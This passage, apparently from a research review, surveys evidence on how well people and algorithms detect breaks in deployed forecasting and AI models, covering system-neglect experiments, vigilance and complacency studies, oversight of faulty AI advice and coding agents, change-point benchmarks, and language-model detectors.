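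Subjects corrected too much in stable conditions and too little in unstable ones, and they lost more accuracy in the stable conditions. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues later repeated the two most extreme treatments with 135 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 139 at the University of Michigan, and reported the results in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*. The replication was part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, which retested ten prominent papers. These students came somewhat closer to the best weights than the original subjects did, but erred in the same direction at both universities.

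| Treatment | Best weight on the latest error | Original study | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With these weights, if a forecast of 500 units turned out 20 too low when no permanent change was possible, the original subjects would raise their next forecast by about 8 units. The fitted equations for the stable treatment also include a pull back towards a level of about 500, so subjects would tend to reverse some of that increase in later forecasts.

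The replication leaves little doubt that the result is real, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Forecasters have almost no room to correct too little when the weight is zero, and little room to correct too much when it is 0.94. A forecaster who always corrected by a moderate amount, for any reason, would therefore produce both results.

*Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, overstates what these experiments found when it tells practitioners that forecasters overreact to short-term shocks and underreact to "fundamental and massive long-term shifts". The experiments compared stable environments with unstable ones, not small shocks with massive shifts in the same environment. Someone who overreacts in a stable environment should, if anything, be quick to notice a real break, though they would also raise many false alarms before it.

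Efforts to correct system neglect have had little success so far. Vinakota (2023), in *Remediating system neglect in judgmental demand forecasting*, tested four interventions on online subjects, and the simplest and least mentally demanding one worked best. How well people adjusted their forecasts was a poor predictor of the forecasts' accuracy.

### Practice helps where signals are clear

In the original urn experiment, the system changed on every trial, so subjects had little chance to get used to any one system. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave 240 students 20 trials each in a single system. They used the same 12 combinations as the original experiment, with 20 students in each, and told the students after every trial which urn each ball had come from.

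The students earned an average of $11.05. They would have earned $8.00 by answering 50% every time and $12.95 by following Bayes' rule, so they closed about three-fifths of that gap. Practice helped little. Relative to Bayes' rule, 131 of the 240 students improved, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. System neglect was strongest in the first four trials, but it still appeared in 40 of 48 comparisons between systems in the last four.

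Earnings improved reliably only with the 90:10 urns when the chance of a switch was 10% or less. To explain this, Li and colleagues described each student's behaviour with two numbers, the amounts added to the stated probability after a blue ball and after a red ball (the second was usually negative). This simple rule can come very close to Bayes' rule without complicated arithmetic, but students have to find the right amounts for each system. The best addition after a blue ball is about 5 points when the chance of a switch is 2% and the signal odds are 1.5, but 58 points when the chance is 20% and the odds are 9.

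Feedback from one trial is often a poor guide to that step size. In one trial with a 2% chance of a switch and signal odds of 9, the steps that would have earned the most earned an average of 76 cents on the system's other sequences and never less than 48. In a trial with a 10% chance and odds of 3, the best steps earned an average of 22 cents on the other sequences and lost 64 cents on one of them. Students learned more in systems where what they learned from one trial applied to the next, even after Li and colleagues allowed for how much room each student had to improve. They caution that the analysis is based on only 12 systems.

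A manager has much less to learn from than the students did. If a real break happens once every 1,000 days, as in the earlier example, a manager would need almost 55 years to experience 20 of them. The students also got immediate and unambiguous feedback, but Li and colleagues expect feedback outside the laboratory to be "delayed, ambiguous, and obscure". They suggest that firms keep better records, impose a waiting period before reacting to signs of change, or adopt policies that limit how freely people can respond. A waiting period would reduce false alarms but would lengthen the detection delay.

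### What else could explain the pattern

Wang and colleagues used the brain scans to look for the source of the distortions. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, tracked people's stated belief that the urn had switched and varied with how sensitive each person was to the chance of a switch. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions tracked the strength of the evidence from each ball and varied with how sensitive each person was to signal quality. The team ruled out some simpler explanations with two control experiments of 30 people each. In one, subjects judged which urn was in use when no switch was possible, and in the other they only typed numbers.

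People who badly misjudged the chance of a switch were no more likely than others to misjudge signal quality, which suggests that these are two separate weaknesses. Someone could therefore allow well for noisy data and still expect breaks far too often.

The scans do not establish why people are insensitive to these numbers. A reviewer of the final version, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (2026), pointed out that several different habits would look like system neglect. Some subjects may have ignored the stated probabilities. Others may have pulled each one towards the average across the experiment, which would make 1% seem higher and 10% seem lower. People may also shade their answers towards 50%, or give too little weight to extreme probabilities. And many people reason badly with conditional probabilities presented as percentages,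 so the way the experimenters described the urns may have caused some of the insensitivity.

In reply, Wang and colleagues cited the 2005 experiments. The matched sequences count against the idea that subjects shaded their answers towards 50%, because a subject who did only that would have given the same answer in every setting. The colour-guessing task, which didn't ask for probabilities, also counts against it. Neither result rules out a pull towards the average, since subjects in both experiments saw many systems and could have treated each one as more typical than it was.

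The practice experiment is a better test of that explanation. Each student saw only one system, so their answers couldn't be pulled towards an average across systems, yet 43 of 48 comparisons still showed system neglect. The pattern was somewhat weaker than in 2005, as we would expect if a pull towards the average had caused part of the original effect. Students may still have brought expectations from everyday life about how often things change. The journal's editors concluded that the imaging study alone can't fully separate the explanations, although the earlier work partly eases the concern.

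The best display for human monitors depends on the cause. If people misread percentages, showing them how many of the last hundred alarms were real might help. If they barely attend to the system, describing it more clearly may make no difference.

### From urns to deployed models

People overreact when data are noisy and breaks are rare, as is the case for many deployed models. The urn experiments did not test switch probabilities below 1% per draw, but if the pattern holds at lower rates, people who watch such a model will mostly err by seeing breaks that haven't happened. In a sudden lockdown, by contrast, the environment has been stable but the signal is very clear. The two distortions then act in opposite directions, and the table of implied answers suggests that people may judge the evidence fairly well.

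People who do worse than Bayes' rule in these experiments may still do as well as an automated monitor. The Bayesian calculation uses the exact contents of both urns, the exact chance of a switch, and the facts that every trial starts with the red urn and that at most one switch can occur. The designer of a real monitor has none of this information and has to guess the settings.

With the wrong settings, a program can do worse than the people in these studies. Suppose a designer sets up a Bayesian monitor for a 10% chance of a switch and signal odds of 9, but the true values are 1% and 1.5. After one blue ball, the monitor puts the probability of a switch at 50%, when the right answer is 1.5% and a typical person would say about 7%. If the settings and the true values are swapped, the monitor gives 1.5%, when the right answer is 50% and a typical person would say about 20%. A designer can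 correct a setting permanently, whereas 20 trials of practice barely changed people's habits. But the people had the true values on screen, and the program did not have them.

The urn experiments also did not test how well people use outside information, because subjects could learn about a switch only from the colour of the balls. Someone monitoring a deployed model might also learn of a change from outside the data, for example by hearing a lockdown announced.

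Most of the subjects were students, and few were experts in anything resembling the task, which could bias the results either way. The Chicago subjects answered an advertisement meant to attract people comfortable with probability, so they may have been better at this kind of reasoning than most managers. But an experienced fraud investigator may have learned which signals are reliable in their field, and couldn't use that knowledge when drawing coloured balls.

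The urn experiments also differed from work in penalizing false alarms and missed changes equally. A firm that shuts down a good model loses a very different amount from one that keeps a broken model. Massey and Wu note that changing course is expensive, which may justify reacting slowly. They also expect people with a stake in the old regime, such as retailers that own many physical shops, to be slower to accept that it has ended.

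Perhaps the largest difference is that every subject knew a change might be coming and had to answer a question about it after every ball. Even at the 2% setting, a switch is expected in about 18% of ten-draw trials, compared with about 1% of ten-day periods in the shop. Few managers have to estimate each morning how likely their forecasting model is to have stopped working, and people tend to lose attention when they watch for a long time and almost nothing happens.

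## Whether people keep watching a system that usually works

A manager who supervises a sales model has other work to do, unlike the subjects in the urn experiments. The urn results suggest that the manager will see too many breaks, while research on people who wait for rare events suggests that the manager will miss real ones. Both can be true, because a manager can look at very little of the evidence and still overreact to what they see.

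### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, and the observer had to report each skip.

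Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review of vigilance research. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling observers to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance helped but urging people to be especially attentive did not, so a firm can't rely on reminding its staff to stay alert.

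Researchers still disagree about why detections decline during a watch. In many studies, observers could distinguish signals from non-signals as well as before but became less willing to report one, so both their detections and their false alarms fell. The National Academies' review suggests that they may have learned how rare the signals were. Other experiments found a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate raise a third possibility, that people stop looking for part of the watch. In Lorden's trade-off, an observer who is only less willing to report accepts a longer delay in return for fewer false alarms, while one who has lost sensitivity or looked away has become a worse detector.

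Unlike the brief signal in Mackworth's experiment, a structural break persists, so a manager who misses it on Monday can still see it on Tuesday. Few managers watch a dashboard for two hours at a time, as Mackworth's subjects did. The vigilance decrement therefore matters most in control rooms, and other mechanisms better explain why someone might miss a break for weeks.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The automation sometimes missed one, and the person was supposed to catch it. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

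After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while people whose automation varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied, so boredom alone can't explain the result. People with several tasks shifted their attention away from the one that seemed to need no supervision.

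A deployed model that has performed steadily for a year creates much the same conditions. Parasuraman's later review with Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Making the automation visibly less reliable isn't much of a remedy. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

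Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who checks an AI system's output. If the system errs with probability p and the worker catches an error with probability q, then

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

If a system errs with probability p and a check catches a share q of its errors, checking raises accuracy by p × q. Suppose a check costs the worker £1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. The bonus for correct output must then be at least £1/(0.8p) to make checking worthwhile. That is £12.50 if the system errs one time in ten, but £1,250 if it errs one time in 1,000. The paper proves that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the system improves.

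### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss things that stay in plain view when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked observers to search artificial baggage X-rays for a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from about 7% to about 30%. This happens partly because observers who rarely find a target get used to answering "absent" and do so sooner.

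Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

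About three or four in 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The British shop's breaks are rarer, at one in 1,000 days. Some caution is correct when events are this rare, and Shiryaev's rule also requires more evidence when breaks are rarer. But a radiologist who needs more evidence before reporting a cancer will miss more cancers, and a manager who needs more evidence before reporting a break will miss more breaks.

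*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets, so that people find something more often, did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

### Alarms that are usually false

An automated monitor doesn't get bored, but someone has to respond to its alarms. Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as few problems as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains the resulting cry-wolf effect, in which people lose trust after frequent false alarms and respond more slowly or not at all.

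Hospitals use the term alarm fatigue for staff responding less after frequent false or unimportant alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and reports that staff silence, disable or ignore them. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes a simulation with 30 care providers, half of whom had alarm thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. That group had fewer alarms and responded to a higher proportion of them. Across all 30, providers who felt more overloaded responded less, with a correlation of −0.54. The experiment can't show whether providers failed to respond because they distrusted the alarms or because they lacked time, since those with fewer alarms also had less to do.

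The problem would be worse for the shop chain with 1,000 separate monitors and a false alarm almost every day. If a real break occurs once in 1,000 days, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. Even if a CUSUM detects the break within a fortnight, it is of little use if the manager has stopped opening its messages.

### Abandoning a model that has not changed

People also make the opposite mistake and give up on a sound model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others made their own forecasts, with or without seeing the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then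 chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. On a five-point scale, their confidence in it averaged 2.49, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing a person's forecasts go wrong did not consistently reduce confidence in that person. The aversion to the model persisted in a second task, predicting US states' rankings for airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

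This behaviour can easily be mistaken for quick break detection. The model in these studies never changed. Its average earnings imply that it came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, so someone who watched 15 forecasts would typically have seen 12 that missed by more than that. If the admissions process had changed after the fifteenth forecast, everyone who then dropped the model would have seemed to spot the break at once, even though they would have dropped it anyway. An error tracker guards against this mistake by comparing new errors with a baseline, but people who had seen only 15 forecasts had little idea what errors were normal.

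Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, so algorithm aversion isn't a general dislike of machines. It seems to arise when people see an algorithm make mistakes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be flawless, so they give each error too much weight. A manager could therefore neglect a model for months and then overreact to its first conspicuous mistake.

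In their follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it slightly. Company planners often have this freedom when they react to an AI system's errors.

### Recent experiments with faulty AI

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses a chess experiment with 100 participants and 30 trials, the closest laboratory equivalent of a model breaking in use. In one group, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time in the first 20 trials and 20% of the time in the last 10. People chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten trials before the drop and 21% of the time in the five trials after it, which is about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. In the last five trials, they recovered to 33%. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no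 comparable decline.

Some of the initial collapse was unavoidable, because even a good monitor would have needed a few trials to detect the drop. Suppose a CUSUM were updated after each trial with whether the advice was right, and raised an alarm when its running total reached three more wrong answers than right ones. It would take four or five trials to detect the drop and give a false alarm about once in 135 trials. By the last five trials, it would usually have raised its alarm.

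The slow recovery doesn't prove that people failed to notice the bad advice. Someone who noticed would still have to find a good move unaided. Only 4 of the 48 people Liu could assess individually returned to 90% of their earlier score, but they had earned that score with good advice.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a similar sequence that Dratsch and colleagues set up for 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

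Wrong advice does less damage in some settings. In another dataset that Liu reanalysed, dermatology professionals were right on 51% of the relevant cases before seeing wrong advice and 44% afterwards. Among non-experts judging art, accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. The non-experts who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so some of them may have been ignoring the AI rather than detecting its errors.

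Programmers often miss faults in code that appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs with little help. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

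The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although practice may also have helped.

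A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The pattern still fits Parasuraman's result, in which people kept checking automation whose reliability kept changing.

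The programmers also had an easier job than most people who supervise deployed models, because a third of their tasks contained a hidden defect. People who check such work tend to use quick cues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several from earlier studies, including fluent writing, citations and code that passes its tests. All three can still be present after a model has started to go wrong.

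Human oversight worked better in a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught such errors, and the combination made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists counted the fabrications themselves, so the 6.5% may leave out any that none of them noticed. They were also assessing a new system, not one that had been reliable for a year.

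### Explanations and confidence

Explanations have done little to help people catch errors. In a logical-reasoning study that Liu reanalysed, neither explanations nor a tutorial measurably improved people's answers when the AI was wrong. The tutorial did help people who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately, reducing the average error in their estimates from 1.67 to 1.14.

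In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce doctors' deference to AI and sometimes increase their trust in a wrong recommendation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a model greatly reduced its benefit to doctors, and having the model show further reasoning did not restore that benefit.

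People's reports of their own effort were more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect. They also spent nearly twice as long on those tasks (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). A firm could learn more about whether people are really checking a model from the time they spend on it than from their stated confidence.

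### Users who feel the consequences

These experiments may underrate front-line users, who don't have to watch a model to notice that it has failed. Bad outputs make their own work harder, as when nurses reported that they were getting too many sepsis alerts. This also gives them a reason to catch errors without a bonus.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that it was following instructions differently and had changed its coding style, although the company had announced no update. Their forum posts revealed the change about 168 hours after it began. No production monitor had raised an alarm, but a week is still a long delay for software that people use every minute. The example includes no count of complaints about changes that had not happened, so it can't show how reliable such complaints are.

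People with a stake in the result don't always pay attention. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists, some of them professionals, filmed AI-written scripts without correcting phrases the AI had plainly made up, even though they were the experts in the field and the AI was only there to help.

Users notice some failures much more easily than others. A nurse hears every unnecessary alert but gets no signal when a model fails to warn about a patient who is getting worse. A shop assistant sees empty shelves long before anyone sees that the model has been ordering slightly too much. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that a decline in a model's performance may do significant harm before clinicians detect it. It also cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare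 tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Many of the rest may have no monitor except the clinicians who use them.

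## Benchmark tests of algorithms and language models

Lorden's bound describes the best possible detector. Several groups have tested how well actual methods find breaks in real or realistic series, and their main difficulty has been deciding what counts as a correct answer.

### The Turing Institute benchmark

*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2022) used human judgments as the correct answers for real data. Its benchmark, developed at the Alan Turing Institute in London, has 37 real series, including oil prices, national GDP and records from around the time Britain made seat belts compulsory. Eight data scientists and machine-learning researchers marked abrupt changes on charts, with five people working on each series.

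People and programs had the same information. The charts had no titles, dates or values, so nobody could recognize the 2008 financial crisis and mark it from memory, and Van den Burg and Williams avoided recruiting people who knew the subjects well, such as experts on oil prices.

The annotators mostly agreed. When each person's marks were compared with those of the other four, the median F1 score was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five artificial series with known answers, hidden among the real ones, tested whether the annotators were also right. Four contained one change each, so the five annotators had 20 chances to find a change, and they found 17. Two of the three misses were on a series with a repeating pattern, where another annotator marked several changes that weren't there. The fifth series had no change, and none of the annotators marked one.

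The benchmark then tested 13 detection methods and a baseline that always reports no change. The table gives average F1 scores for some of them on the single-variable series.

| Method | Default settings | Best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| PELT | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Baseline that never reports a change | 0.65 | 0.65 |
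| Prophet | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Kernel change-point analysis | 0.12 | 0.69 |

With default settings, nine of the 13 methods scored below the baseline, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin. Binary segmentation, a method from 1974, did best. It splits a series at the point that most improves the fit, then does the same to each part.

The baseline owes part of its success to the scoring. To avoid dividing by zero, the benchmark treats the first observation of every series as a change that everyone has found. Suppose all five annotators mark one real change. The baseline then has a precision (the share of reported changes that are right) of 1 and a recall (the share of true changes reported) of ½, so

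F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

A method that finds the real change but adds two false alarms has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, so it also scores 0.67. Under this measure, two false alarms cancel out the value of finding the break, which few firms would accept if missing a break were expensive.

The last column of the table is an upper limit. For each series, van den Burg and Williams tried many settings and kept the one that best matched the annotators' marks. Nobody could choose settings this way for a new series, because it requires already having the marks.

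### People as the answer key

The human score of about 0.9 measures how well people agreed with one another, while the score of 0.70 for the best program on default settings measures how well it agreed with people. The scores therefore don't show that people detect changes better. Because human marks are the answer key, the test can't show a program outperforming people. If all five annotators overlook a real change and a program finds it, that counts as a false alarm.

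Annotators generally agreed on three changes in the series for US business inventories, yet no program scored above 0.65 on it, even with the best settings. The annotators' marks alone can't show whether they saw something real that the methods can't represent or were all misled by the same pattern.

The benchmark also doesn't measure detection delay. Annotators and most of the programs had the whole of each series to work with. A program's mark counted as correct if it fell within five observations of a human one, before or after. Dating a drop is much easier with 100 later observations on the chart than on the day it happens. The students in the urn experiments, who saw one ball at a time, faced a problem closer to a manager's.

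### Slowdowns in software

Software firms time their programs after each revision, and a lasting increase in running time suggests that a revision slowed the program. Costa, Tucci and colleagues collected such timings from Oracle, SAP and the database company MongoDB for *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026). They adapted the Turing benchmark's annotation tool and recruited 14 people with experience in software performance, ten of whom co-wrote the study. Five people annotated each of 1,154 series.

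The median agreement score was 0.93, but the five annotators disagreed much more than this suggests. They marked 5,815 distinct changes, of which 2,529 were marked by only one person and 618, or about 11%, by all five. The score can still be high because it counts a mark as right if any one of the other four people made it. Disagreement was greatest on the series that annotators found hardest. In a third of their judgments, they were unsure or found the task impossible.

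A firm that relies on one expert to spot breaks should therefore expect a different expert to report a different set. Experts also take a long time to review many charts. The median chart took 11 seconds, but the average was 101, and at that average one person would need more than three days to go through MongoDB's tests once.

Costa and colleagues tested 12 detection methods. The methods' average F1 score was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Only 3% of the changes that kernel change-point analysis reported with default settings were correct, compared with 86% after tuning. Binary segmentation again did best without tuning, finding 83% of the suspected changes with a precision of 94%.

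Results on one firm's data did not reliably predict results on another's. The average default score was 0.84 on Oracle's series, which rarely had more than one change, but 0.67 on MongoDB's and 0.65 on SAP's. In its own monitoring, MongoDB deliberately accepts extra false alarms, a choice that an F1 score penalizes, because missing a slowdown does it more harm than investigating a false one.

Costa and colleagues caution that their rankings favour methods that match human perception. The annotators marked changes that looked worth investigating, and the study didn't check whether developers had confirmed them as real slowdowns. Using experts instead of general data scientists therefore doesn't ensure that the labels used to score the methods are correct.

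### Contests with known breaks

Detection algorithms can be tested on artificial series with known breaks. In 2025 ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, sponsored a contest with $100,000 in prizes, hosted on the competition platform CrunchDAO. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* gave entrants 10,000 labelled series to learn from. Each series had roughly 1,000 to 5,000 observations and a marked boundary, and programs had to score how likely it was that the underlying process had changed there. The contest ranked programs by AUROC, which measures how well their scores separated series with breaks from those without.

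Inni Dynamics' *Structural Break Detection* describes the seventh-placed entry, which had an AUROC of 0.883 on new data. Hong and Gu reached 0.886 on the public leaderboard. These are good scores, but the programs were given the location of each possible break and all the data on both sides of it. If a program's outputs for series with and without breaks followed normal distributions with the same spread, a program with an AUROC of 0.883 that wrongly flagged 5% of the series without breaks would find only about half of the breaks. Some of the breaks it missed may have been too small for any method to find.

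The 2026 edition is much closer to real monitoring. CrunchDAO gave each program a long history without a break, then released between 10 and 1,000 new observations one at a time. Half of the series broke at an unknown point among the new observations. After each observation, the program had to output its confidence that a break had already happened, without using later observations or revising earlier answers. Entries closed on 1 October 2026.

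The contest scored these answers by calculating a separate AUROC at each time step t, comparing series that had already broken with those that had not. It then took a weighted average:

score = Σ w(t) × AUROC(t) / Σ w(t)

where w(t) is the number of broken series at that step multiplied by the number of unbroken ones. A program that declared a break every time, or simply became more confident as time passed, would score 0.5, the same as guessing. This deals with the watcher who is never late because they raise an alarm every morning.

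The score measures delay only loosely, though. If a series breaks at observation 200 of 800, it counts as broken for about 600 time steps. A program that took 14 observations to detect the break, roughly CUSUM's delay in the earlier example, would be at a disadvantage for only 14 of those steps. A slow but accurate detector could therefore do well. The score also doesn't test whether a program can set a sensible alarm threshold.

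The competition did not test people at detecting breaks, because entrants had to submit code. But its format would suit a direct comparison of people and algorithms. Researchers could show people a sample of the same series, one observation at a time, and report delays and false alarms for both. ADIA Lab has kept the 2025 task open as a benchmark, with models from the original top ten teams as fixed baselines.

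### Language models that tune detectors

In both studies with human annotators, most methods performed much better with good settings, so a language model that could choose those settings would be useful. *EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes and runs its own detection code. The agent starts with summary statistics and an unlabelled chart, picks several of eight existing methods, and repeatedly modifies the code. It keeps a change only if the change improves the F1 score on data with known breaks. When small changes stop helping, it tries a different approach, and it finally combines parts of its best attempts.

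The team compared the agent with three other language-model agents on four datasets, using four language models. The agent had or tied for the highest average F1 score in 11 of the 16 comparisons. One dataset contained longer series with several breaks, made by joining short stretches from the 2025 ADIA contest. The agent's scores on that dataset ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, depending on the language model.

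The closest comparison with humans used recordings of a honeybee's dance. The task is to find where one type of movement changes to another. With settings that Jiang and colleagues chose by hand, the best of the eight methods scored 0.570. The agent averaged 0.635 with GPT-5.4 and 0.576 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.543 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.496 with GPT-4o. Each figure is an average of three runs, so small differences mean little. No human analyst had the same time and feedback as the agent to improve the settings.

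The agent also needs examples of past breaks, and it can fit them too closely. In one run on the bee data, it reached 0.863 on the series it used to choose modifications, but no run scored above 0.682 on the test data. A firm whose model has broken twice in ten years would have few examples to give it. The agent may be more useful for frequent changes, such as software slowdowns, than for rare structural breaks.

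### Language models that read

Reading text can provide outside information that better settings don't. In the Federal Reserve study described earlier, Yi and colleagues also combined a language model's reading of the minutes with detectors that use market data. One of these detectors, PCMCI, estimates which economic series lead others and raises an alarm when that pattern changes.

| Method | Policy turns found, out of 26 | Share of alarms that matched a turn |
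|---|---|---|
| Minutes, with a statistical check | 20 | 87% |
| Best detector using only market data | 17 | 71% |
| PCMCI alone | 9 | 69% |
| Minutes combined with PCMCI | 23 | 77% |

Market data helped to find turns that the minutes missed, such as the interest-rate rise of March 2023, soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It also produced more unmatched alarms. Yi and colleagues examined the combined method's seven unmatched alarms and classified each as an early sign of a turn or a smaller change in policy. But something relevant happens near almost any date in 15 years of monetary policy, so a researcher can explain away most false alarms afterwards.

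A statistical check tested whether 14 market and economic series behaved differently in the 90 days before and after each date the language model proposed. All 23 dates from Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed, as did all 27 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the team repeated the study. The check added little, because it is unclear how often a randomly chosen date would also pass.

The reported speed is misleading too. The study dates 18 of the 20 turns found in the minutes to the exact day of the event, but those are the dates of the meetings, and the Federal Reserve usually publishes its minutes three weeks later. The Fed announces its decisions on the day of the meeting, so a trader reading the news in December 2015 would have known about the first rate rise since the financial crisis about three weeks before this system could have read the minutes. A version that read the announcements might be just as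 quick, but the study didn't test one.

### Hindsight

A language model may also recognize a past break because its training data described the break. This is a form of leakage, in which a system has information about the answer it is supposed to work out. Leakage can make a model look good at detecting breaks when it is only recalling them.

*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* shows how easily this can happen. The test used seven series, each with one well-documented break. They included passenger numbers at New York's LaGuardia airport around the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Japan's nuclear output around the Fukushima disaster. Most of the series came from the Turing benchmark, whose designers had removed names and dates so that people couldn't use what they already knew. The language models received the date of each detected break and a description of the data.

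Ten statistical methods, combined by vote, found six of the seven breaks but also raised four false alarms. A single method chosen automatically for each series found three breaks and raised one false alarm. Three language models were then asked to explain the six breaks. With another language model as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 each identified four of the causes and GPT-4o identified two, a total of only 10 correct answers out of 18, even though the models could rely on memory. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may well recall more. That would raise the score on famous events but would not help explain a new break.

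The same study included a small test that the system could not pass from memory. The researchers invented a company whose user numbers jumped after it launched a new product, and hid one memo about the launch among 30 irrelevant documents. The system found the memo and gave the right explanation. When the researchers removed the memo, the system reported that the documents did not explain the change. A firm would want this behaviour, but this is only one case, and the memo stated the cause outright.

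The Federal Reserve study is more exposed to hindsight. Its minutes run from 2010 to 2024, and economists and journalists have written extensively about the policy turns in that period. The team made its answer key by asking GPT-5.5 for the main turns and checking each one against official records. The detector was a different model, so it wasn't marked against its own answers, but both models could have learned the same history. DeepSeek's similar score doesn't rule this out, because DeepSeek could have learned it too.

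The researchers also introduced some hindsight. Their definition of a major turn gives examples such as a first rate rise and the change from describing inflation as "transitory" to "persistent", and the answer key includes events of both kinds. Someone designing the system in 2010 would not have known to include the inflation example.

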